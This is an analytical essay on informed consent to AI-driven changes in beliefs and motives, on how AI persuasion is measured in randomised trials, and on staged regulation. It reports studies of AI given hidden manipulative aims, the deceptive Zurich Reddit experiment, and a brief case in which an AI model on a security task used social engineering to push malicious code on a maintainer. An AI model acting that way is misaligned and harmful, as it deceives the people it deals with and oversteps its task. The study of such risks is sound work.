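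People usually make a big decision by imagining how each option would turn out for them and choosing the best. But they can't properly imagine a transformative experience beforehand, and they don't know whether to judge it by their present preferences or by those they would acquire. Paul illustrates this with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but their enthusiasm may be a result of becoming vampires. The same problem arises when a provider advertises the satisfaction of people whose motives it has altered, since the alteration may have caused their satisfaction.

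One can object that people often make such decisions sensibly by looking at how others like them have fared, and that nobody thinks parents failed to consent to parenthood. Statistics do help, particularly when they include people who went back to their old lives. Paul instead proposes asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. That is a reasonable way to choose parenthood, but a weaker basis for consent when a company or an employer has designed the new preferences for its own benefit.

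Informed consent is easier when the change restores something the person has lost. A man with depression who wants an AI therapist to help him want things again remembers wanting things, so he has a fair idea of what he is agreeing to. Someone who agrees to acquire a loyalty they have never felt has no such memory, so they can meaningfully agree to try the change but not yet to keep it.

### Small steps that add up

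Changing someone's mind through conversation rarely involves one big decision. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, has described how a long series of changes could add up in a society living alongside superintelligent AI that faithfully serves human values. The AI gives people what they want and also influences what they want, so the two keep moving together. Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane mounted on its own front. Most people might approve of each change, even on reflection, yet the society could end up with values that the people at the start would have rejected outright.

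The same thing could happen to one person, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. Suppose that each step leaves 95% of a person's current priorities intact. After *n* steps, the share of the original priorities that survives is

$$0.95^n$$

After 20 steps this comes to about 36%. The share falls below half at the fourteenth step, and no step replaces more than a twentieth of what was there before it.

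The 36% figure assumes that each step falls evenly on old and new priorities and that no lost priority comes back. If every step altered the same 5%, the other 95% would survive indefinitely, whereas if every step replaced a different 5% of the original priorities, none would remain after 20 steps. Real priorities also differ in importance and can't be neatly counted. Even so, the reviewer's point of comparison matters. Suppose she wants to step in once a tenth of someone's priorities have changed. If she compares each month with the month before, she will never see more than a 5% change and will never step in. If she compares each month with the beginning, she will step in at the third month, when about 86% of the original priorities remain.

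One reader of Dearnaley's argument thought he had failed to distinguish two kinds of change. In the reader's view, it is good when people revise how they pursue their deepest values because they have learned something, but almost always bad when those values themselves change for no good reason. The reader therefore wanted the deepest values locked in. Dearnaley replied that he did not know how to sort human values into these two kinds and doubted that most people could sort their own. He also thinks freezing today's values would be a mistake, since they would fit future circumstances badly. A consent process should therefore respond to a large departure from a person's starting point with a review, not an automatic reversal. The reviewer can ask what led to each change, and a person who has learned something can usually say what it was.

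### Persuasion used to obtain the consent

A provider could meet every requirement so far and still use a persuasive AI to obtain the person's consent. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, law professor Jennifer Bard argues that the United States should ban persuasive AI from recruiting people for medical research until someone knows how to control the risk. Her reason is that research ethics boards must approve in advance everything a study shows potential participants, and an AI that adapts to each listener has no fixed text to approve. It could also do things no board would allow a human recruiter to do, such as appearing to one person as a famous scientist and to another as a film star, or taking on the voice and manner of someone the listener trusts.

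Bard adds that drug companies have a strong motive to use such tools, because finding enough participants is the main bottleneck in drug trials. Regulators are also pressing companies to enrol more people from under-represented groups, especially Black Americans, many of whom distrust medical research for good historical reasons. A persuasive avatar could overcome that distrust without making the research more trustworthy.

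Recent evidence supports her choice of target. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had moved very little (0.034 standard deviations), and 40% of the group had never discussed the topic. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved people about ten times as far. An interview about joining a drug trial resembles the open conversation, because the topic is fixed and the person has agreed to discuss it. But people probably hold firmer opinions about taking an experimental drug than about basic income, so the effect on enrolment could be smaller.

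A full moratorium, though, would rule out AI help that could improve understanding, which is often the weakest part of consent today. An AI could rephrase a consent form for someone who reads poorly and answer questions at any hour. A narrower rule would let the AI adapt its vocabulary and examples but forbid it to recommend joining, imitate anyone or earn any reward for enrolments. The board would test the system on simulated participants and read a sample of real transcripts, and a person with no stake in recruitment would ask the participant for their final decision. Until boards can do this testing, Bard's ban is the safer policy for risky trials.

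Researchers have also tried to change people's minds without asking them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary, describes three versions of the experiment. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received another model's guesses at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, used a model to pick the best, and posted it after a delay, typically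 of about 15 minutes.

The team reported deltas for 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those in the forum's style, against 3% for human commenters. Profiling users, the most intrusive part of the design, therefore made almost no difference to the result. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but these rates cover only the 478 that were not later deleted. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, although that count probably includes follow-up replies. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the way the forum's reward system works. A delta is also a public courtesy and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

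The researchers hid that the accounts were automated and also gave them false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity. All of these claims were false. The researchers also falsely told their profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and added that it need not worry about ethics, according to the prompt quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. An AI system cannot check such a statement, so proof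 of consent has to rest on something other than the operator's word.

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, the team later switched from the arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The moderators told their community about the study in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team apologised and decided not to publish.

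The team argued that the study mattered to society and that telling people about the AI would have made it impossible. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers the experiment unethical but more informative for that reason, since real manipulators will not act ethically either. Both points have some merit, but researchers can keep a detail secret without hiding the study. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested AI agents with concealed motives on people who had consented to take part, and told them everything at the end. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that they might receive inaccurate information and corrected it before they left. Velez and colleagues also recruited people who knew they were using a research platform.

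A debriefing suits studies of belief, because the researchers can supply the correct facts. Researchers who changed what people wanted would have no similar correction to offer afterward, so they would need to tell participants more beforehand. Jaidka and Ahmed add that experiments like Zurich's may harm a community as well as its members, and suggest consulting the community first. The community's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them in advance.

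### A graded standard

The *Kaimowitz* judges called informed consent "a requirement of variable demands", which grow as a procedure becomes more experimental, dangerous and intrusive. Clicking "agree" should not be enough to accept a brain implant, but it would be unreasonable to require a signed form for every sermon or advertisement. Applying the judges' principle to mental modification gives three grades of consent.

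| Kind of influence | Examples | What the person should get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | an advertisement, a sermon, a debate with a chatbot that the user started | No formal consent; manipulation remains wrong |
| Targeted influence | a system set to change a particular person's views or wants, through a profile or repeated contact | Notice of who is behind it, what it aims at and that it is an AI; a way to refuse without penalty |
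| Lasting or hard-to-reverse change | months of coaching aimed at motives, brain stimulation, a drug that alters what someone cares about | Written consent, an independent adviser, a waiting period, a trial, comparison with the original baseline, and an exit |

The grade depends on what the provider tries to do and how hard the result would be to undo, not on whether the attempt succeeds. The quiet arguments in the experiment by Velez and colleagues would have moved a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, but a company that used such arguments on its customers would still owe them notice. The Zurich comments also belong in the middle grade, because each one targeted a particular author.

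For the top grade, the independent adviser should have no financial interest in the person's decision and should meet them without the AI present. The law that the California Court of Appeal examined in *Aden v. Younger* is a strict precedent. It gave patients the right to refuse psychosurgery, and those who wanted it had to consent in writing before a witness and could withdraw at any time. According to Gray's summary of the case, three doctors who were not treating the patient also had to confirm the patient's capacity and agree unanimously to the operation. Giving each doctor a veto makes sense for brain surgery, but advice should be enough for coaching or a short course of stimulation.

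The provider should not contact the person during the waiting period. Otherwise a companion app could spend a two-week wait persuading the person to agree. The right length is a matter of judgment, but it should be long enough for the effect of a sales pitch to wear off and for the person to talk to family or friends.

Before any exposure to the program, the person should also record in their own words what they care about most, what they hope will change and what they would be sorry to lose. This baseline is of little use if the program has already started. The person could add conditions, such as "stop if I no longer want to see my sister". The adviser should keep the record, because a provider that held it could edit it or use it to work out how to persuade the person.

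The next step is a trial at the lowest strength that could show an effect, followed by a break. At the end of the break, the person rereads the baseline with the adviser and then decides whether to continue. This answers part of Paul's problem, because they now have some experience of the new motives. It also applies John Doe's lesson, because they decide while the influence is off. If they continue, the adviser repeats the comparison at intervals, always against the original record, so that small steps cannot add up unnoticed.

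Finally, people must be able to leave a trial in practice. The provider should explain beforehand how to stop, pay for any tapering or aftercare, and not charge people or withdraw other services because they stop. If nobody knows how to undo a change, the provider must say so before making it and cannot honestly call it a trial.

### Objections

Requiring an adviser and a waiting period is paternalistic to a degree. Adults marry, emigrate, have children and enter monasteries without either, and critics could fairly ask why someone who wants to become more ambitious should need both. But the procedure mostly delays a choice, and a competent adult can go ahead at the end of it. It also applies only when someone else designs and delivers the change, so people remain free to change themselves by reading, praying or moving to another city. The objection is stronger where advisers can veto the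 change, which is a reason to reserve vetoes for irreversible operations.

Independent advisers take time and money, and a service with millions of users could not provide one for each. A company could avoid most of the expense by not designing its product to alter users' motives in lasting ways, which would keep it out of the top grade. Medicine cannot avoid it so easily. Some people with addiction or severe depression may die during a waiting period, and some will lose their resolve. Urgent treatment should therefore start at once with the most reversible option that works, and the adviser and the baseline can follow within days. The standard will still keep some people from help that would have benefited them, and its designers should count those cases as well as the abuses it prevents.

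The hardest case is the person who has changed and refuses to go back. Imagine a man who tries six weeks of brain stimulation to become more driven at work. In his baseline, he wrote that he would want to stop if he lost interest in his daughters. He has now lost interest in them, but when the adviser reads him the sentence, he dismisses it as the view of a more sentimental man.

Nobody should force him back, because he is a competent adult and these safeguards exist partly to prevent compulsory treatment of the mind. But he consented only to a trial, and the condition he set has been met, so the provider no longer has permission to continue. It should switch the stimulation off for the agreed break, even if he objects. Doing so only withholds a service, which is different from treating him against his will. If his old feelings return, he can decide with both experiences in mind. If they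 don't and he still prefers the new life, he should be free to live it, though his daughters may well feel that the choice belonged to the man he was before the trial.

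## How to measure an AI's power to change minds

Staged limits depend on how well a provider's attempt to change minds works, while the consent standard concerns what the provider tries to do. Applying the limits therefore requires a measure of persuasive power that a company and a regulator would both accept.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers to measure an AI's influence on people with randomised trials, the method medicine uses to test drugs. The cheapest method is to have software search an AI's replies for persuasive arguments. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, says this is not enough because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context.

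### How a persuasion trial works

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding trials so far, on people in Britain, and reported them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the trials on opinions, each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the answers to three questions, since a single answer is noisier. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader or to a control group. Without random assignment, the people who talked to the AI might differ from the others in some way that also made them easier to persuade.

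Participants then exchanged text messages with their partner for up to ten turns, typically over about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or a program. Afterwards they answered the three questions again.

People in the control group also had a conversation, but with an AI that talked about a neutral subject. They are needed because some people give a different answer the second time for reasons that have nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose that the average rating goes from 40 to 54 among people who talked to the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The percentage-point shift is then

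$$(54 - 40) - (41 - 40) = 13$$

The last step is a follow-up weeks or months later, to see how much of the shift is left.

Results from trials with different control groups are hard to compare. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that argued for the same side as the AI, so they measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. An AI will usually look weaker in that comparison than in one with a control group that made small talk. Any limit expressed in points therefore has to specify the control group too.

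How well an AI persuades people can also depend on whether they know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. People who thought their partner was human argued back, which made them think of more reasons for their own view. Those who thought it was an AI assumed they could not change its mind, so they mostly listened, and it persuaded them more. The difference shrank when the researchers said the AI was open to persuasion. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI", though meant as a safeguard, may therefore lower people's resistance, so a regulator should ask for trials both with and without it.

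### How many people a trial needs

Ratings vary a great deal from person to person, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If the standard deviation is 20 and the difference is 2 points, then

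$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 400}{4} = 1{,}568$$

Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,600 people per group, including a small allowance for dropouts. A 1-point difference would take four times as many people, and a 4-point difference a quarter as many.

Adjusting for the first rating can reduce these numbers, because it removes the part of the spread that existed before the persuasion began. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, only 36% of the variance remains (1 − 0.8²), and about 565 people per group are enough. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their time and budget allowed instead of doing this kind of calculation, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader. Their main comparisons have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, small enough to detect a difference of a little over 2 points most of the time.

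A company could also game the limits by running a small trial. With only 100 people per group and no adjustment for the first rating, a trial would miss a 5-point difference more often than not, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant effect. Regulators should therefore require the top of the margin of error to fall below the limit, which would give companies a reason to recruit more people.

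### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues first released their results in June 2026. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In the opinion trials, the researchers told the models to rely on information, which had worked best in earlier research. They also gave the humans a lot of help.

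| Human persuaders | Number | Help they received | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
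| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners came from 1,154 members of the public who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The AI was still more persuasive than every group, shifting opinions by about 13 points. No individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

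The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have helped slightly or not at all. In an analysis combining both rounds, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

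The coached debaters did match the AI when the researchers held it to about the debaters' speed and length. Before coaching, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

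Conversations with more claims may differ in other ways too, so that correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The test also changed speed and length together, and nobody knows which matters more. Designers can still adjust both, but a slow, brief AI remains as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and its operator can run thousands of copies.

This result also complicates the idea of rational persuasion, because each message may look like honest argument even though the person has no realistic chance to check it. The unrestricted AI made about one checkable claim every 23 seconds in a typical conversation. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

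### From opinions to actions, and months later

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to raise money for Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Linch objects that people may decide differently about real donations than about fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to a decision like Grant's to borrow $40,000.

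*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar result for petitions. In a study of 14,779 British adults, one conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to 40%. But changing opinions and prompting action are partly separate skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically. A limit based only on opinion ratings could therefore miss a system that is good at getting people to act.

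Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the team surveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion trials again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1, earlier conversations with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on what they gave. The remaining 1.9 points suggest that the AI did change some opinions, because people who had only been polite to the researchers would have had little reason to keep giving the same answers months later.

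### The 2025 studies

Hackenburg and colleagues' results are stronger than most earlier ones. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies in a 2025 meta-analysis and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the results varied widely, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average over such different tests is a poor guide to what a recent model can do in conversation.

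In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had people talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Simon reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts do. He also describes a 2025 study in *Science*, part of AISI's research, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. The average shift was around 10 points, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages.

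In the *Science* study, as in the Zurich experiment, personalisation made little difference to how persuasive a model was. Training a finished model further for persuasion raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Testing only the version a company sells can therefore understate how persuasive a misuser could make it, especially if the misuser can download the model and retrain it. Tests should also cover a version that somebody has tried hard to make persuasive.

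### How well a model manipulates and how often it tries

Most of these trials measured open argument, but an employer or fraudster may hide their aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested the effect of hidden aims on 233 people. Participants considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the AI tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer the person towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

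In the purchasing decisions, about 60% of ratings shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative version, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful version (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful, and fewer than a third mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The list of tactics added little, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

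The choices were imaginary, and the researchers had designed the harmful options to look attractive, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would make such mistakes with their own money. The comparison between the versions is more useful. It suggests that a hidden aim can cause most of the harm without expert tactics, so someone misusing an AI would not need a psychologist to write its instructions.

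Akbulut and colleagues measured whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed people's minds separately from how often it tried to manipulate them. They checked whether people changed their views and whether people then acted on those views, for example by giving up part of a bonus. To measure attempts, they had another model search the transcripts of the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. When they told Gemini to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did.

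On policy questions, the two versions of the AI were about equally successful, and both beat the slanted cards. On health, the version with manipulative instructions was best at reversing people's preferences between supplements, but the version with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, reports that the AI was least effective on health and that success in one field did not predict success in another. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison. A company that tests only American adults on politics therefore learns little about what its model could do to Indian patients.

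Both measurements are useful, but for different safeguards. How often a model manipulates without instructions matters most for ordinary products, where nobody may have intended any harm. For deliberate misuse, the safeguard should limit how well the model succeeds when told to manipulate, because the misuser writes the instructions. However, the success figures count everyone who changed their mind, including people persuaded by a good argument.

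### Why the effects are hard to see outside the laboratory

Tadepalli looked for AI influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, though it should be visible in elections if an AI can shift opinions by 13 points in 15 minutes. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that money and lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

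That is weak evidence about conversation, because an advert cannot answer back and parties lose elections for many reasons. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more telling. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the campaign had texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would have replied. Even if every one of them had shifted by the full 13 points, the average across the 100,000 would have moved by

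$$0.017 \times 13 \approx 0.22 \text{ points}$$

Foreign influence operations have had the same difficulty. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon explains this by arguing that persuading people is easy but getting their attention is hard. Participants in a trial are paid to read what the AI writes, whereas a voter can ignore a text message. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though AI produces arguments almost for free, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

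Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, estimates that AI's persuasive ability outside experiments is between that of an average person and an average professional, and gives this impression more weight than the experimental results. Linch argues that if AI could already do most persuasion work at a professional level, industries that depend on persuasion should be adopting it as fast as software firms have. Instead, their use of AI looks typical of office work.

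One reply is that chatbots already have people's attention. Hackenburg points out in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that 900 million people talk to a chatbot every week. A company that controlled one of these products would not need to send anyone a text message. But people mostly come with their own questions, so reaching them does not guarantee that they will discuss what the operator wants. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, quiet arguments inside a general chatbot had very little effect.

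Public evidence also has gaps. Tadepalli looked at politics and social media and deliberately left out other kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Private conversations rarely leave a public record, and reports on influence operations can cover only those that investigators found. AI systems may also try to persuade people without being asked. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was given a cybersecurity challenge and used social engineering (tricks that exploit people's trust) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

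Linch expects AI to exceed the best human persuaders fairly soon, and notes that practical and ethical constraints keep experiments from showing everything current models can do. The experiments also lag behind the technology. Companies have released stronger models since Hackenburg and colleagues finished their main trials in May 2026.

For safeguards, the most important answer is that inattention protects people much better from some misusers than from others. A reply rate of 1.7% is a failure for a political campaign that needs millions of votes, but a fraudster who got the same rate from 100,000 messages would have 1,700 conversations, and a single victim like Grant would bring in $70,000. An employer can make daily sessions with an AI coach part of the job, and a government can make them compulsory for prisoners or schoolchildren. In those cases the misuser already has the person's attention,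 so the laboratory results are the better guide. The election results are reassuring about mass political persuasion in places where people can close the app.

### What the trials leave out

None of these trials measured lasting changes in motives. A person may support a policy more strongly only because she has learned a new fact about it. Donations come closer to measuring motives, but a participant could give an extra 21 pence because she now thinks the charity is efficient, not because she cares more about children.

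The trials also provide little evidence about long relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers who typed to each other for about 14 minutes, and they say that repeated conversations might sustain or compound the effects. Gressel and colleagues ran a longer friendship trial, lasting seven days, but it was small. Gausen reports on longer AISI studies in which people sought out AI companionship more while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI made only moderate efforts to build a relationship. The growing desire for companionship, despite falling enjoyment, is some of the closest evidence so far to a changed motive. Asking users only whether they enjoyed the conversations would have missed it.

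Nobody has tested methods in combination, such as months of conversation along with either control over everything the person reads or a drug that lowers anxiety. The AI coach's influence on the worker would also combine with her fear of losing her wage, which no trial reproduces.

Researchers also have to exclude some of the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Even among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to move towards harmful purchases. Results from healthy volunteers may therefore understate the danger to someone who is ill, lonely or in debt.

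Averages can hide the worst cases. An average shift of 2 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 25 moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. For a regulator, the second possibility is much worse. Ruling out rare harm also takes many participants. If none of 3,000 participants changes drastically, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

### A trial of changed motives

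A better trial could recruit people who agree to let an AI try to give them a new interest. They would see a list of harmless interests, such as birdwatching, choral singing or learning Welsh, and cross out any they would mind acquiring. The researchers would pick one of the rest at random without telling them which. Participants would know that the AI was trying to change what they want, as consent requires, but would find it harder to give the answers the researchers hoped for. Since the change might last, participants would also get the protections of the strictest consent grade.

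The trial would run for twelve weeks with four groups. The first would talk to an AI that tried to build up the chosen interest. The second would talk to an AI with no such aim but see a news and video feed selected to encourage the interest. The third would get the AI from the first group and the feed from the second, and the fourth would get an ordinary feed and an AI with no such aim. Suppose the conversations alone raised a measure of the interest by 4 points and the feed alone by 3. A rise of 7 in the third group would mean that the effects add up, while a rise of 12 would mean that the methods strengthen each other.

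After twelve weeks, the AI and the feed would stop for a month, and staff who did not know each person's group would then take the measurements:

- What the person would give up: they choose between cash and, say, a singing workshop, and the cash offer rises until they take it.
- What they do unprompted: a diary of their free time, including anything they have dropped to make room for the interest.
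- Whether the want depends on a belief: staff correct everything that the AI exaggerated, then repeat the cash offers. If the person no longer wants the workshop, the AI had mainly changed what they believed.
- Whether they enjoy it: a want that grows while the enjoyment falls is a warning sign.

The researchers would repeat these measurements after six months and a year, and report both the average change and how many people changed a great deal. Any participant who wanted to lose the interest would get help doing so.

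If a third of participants dropped out, the trial would have to start with 9,600 people to finish with 1,600 in each group. It could then detect a 2-point effect of either method alone, but a difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects would have to be larger to be detected. Akbulut and colleagues recruited about as many people, but for a single session each. At two hours a week and £12 an hour, payments to participants alone would come to about £2.8 million. A developer of frontier models could afford that for a major release, though probably not for every update.

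Even this trial would cover only motives that people don't mind acquiring. An employer who wants a worker to stop caring about her evenings at home faces more resistance, and no ethics board should let researchers test that. The trial's results would probably overstate an AI's power over someone who objects and can leave, but they could understate its power over someone who needs the job.

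## How to set limits on extreme persuasion in stages

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. The victims complain, journalists and courts investigate, and legislators respond. Extreme persuasion could disable this process, because people whose motives have changed may not want to complain, and an AI can persuade the voters and legislators who would decide on the rules. This is the main argument for setting broad limits early. A legislature can lift a limit that proves unnecessary, though people will have lost a few years of benefits. If it acts too late, the public may not notice that it needs a limit, or may no longer want one.

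*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how a whole society's beliefs could come to depend on the few people who run the machines, if machines held most of the power to persuade. An AI that persuaded millions of people directly could also change mass opinion faster than political institutions could respond. Linch worries that AI could also entrench preferences that people would not have reached by reflecting well, and that those preferences would then shape later decisions.

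There is little evidence so far that such influence lasts. Most of the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within ten months, so people have time to reconsider after a single conversation. The argument applies mainly to systems that stay in contact with people and can renew the effect before it fades.

Whether an early limit is worthwhile also depends on how well it works and how long it stays. Suppose it costs *c* a year in lost benefits and lasts *T* years. Without it, there is a probability *p* of lasting harm of size *L*, and the limit prevents a fraction *q* of that harm. The limit is then worth having if

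$$p\,q\,L > c\,T$$

If the harm from extreme persuasion would be 100 times the loss from one year of a limit, a two-year limit that everyone obeys is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. If the limit prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4%. If it also stays in force for twenty years because nobody wants to give up the power it confers, the threshold rises to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people who both fear extreme persuasion can disagree about limits.

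### The case against early limits

Limits that treat all persuasion alike would hinder persuasion that people want as well as fraud. Burtell and Woodside give the example of a doctor who encourages a patient to exercise but sees them only every few months. An AI could check in as often as was useful and draw on what had worked for other patients. Linch notes that short conversations with an AI can significantly reduce belief in conspiracy theories for months.

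Limits also restrain only those who obey them. Burtell and Woodside warn that a ban on commercial use could shift persuasive power towards states and criminals. Google DeepMind admits in its safety rules that the security levels it recommends will work only if every frontier developer adopts them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the rival. One company can reasonably adopt such a clause, but if all of them did, standards could fall to just above those of the least careful.

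The most serious objection to early limits is that whoever enforces them could gain the kind of influence they are meant to prevent. An official who decides which AI is too persuasive could restrict the opposition's chatbot and exempt the government's own information service. Designers can reduce this danger by writing limits that ignore the content of an argument. A cap on reply length, for example, is harder to use against one party than a ban on "divisive" persuasion. Free-speech law also favors limits that ignore content. Someone must still grant exemptions and decide when a limit ends, so a scheme needs expiry dates and published reasons from the start.

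### Simpler proposals

A single rule would be easier to write than limits set in stages. Burtell and Woodside considered four possibilities, beginning with a ban. A successful ban would prevent all the harm, but almost anything can persuade people. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve diners' opinion of Thailand. A ban on every means of persuasion would forbid much of AI, and a narrower one would leave loopholes. Lawmakers could instead reserve powerful systems for a few trusted governments and companies. But few countries can block foreign internet traffic, and many governments would not trust one another with the technology.

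Rules could also require AI to identify itself, perhaps through a hidden signature in its text. That would help someone like Grant. But Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI can persuade people who know it is an AI, and Tomaino's experiments suggest that knowing this may even lower their resistance.

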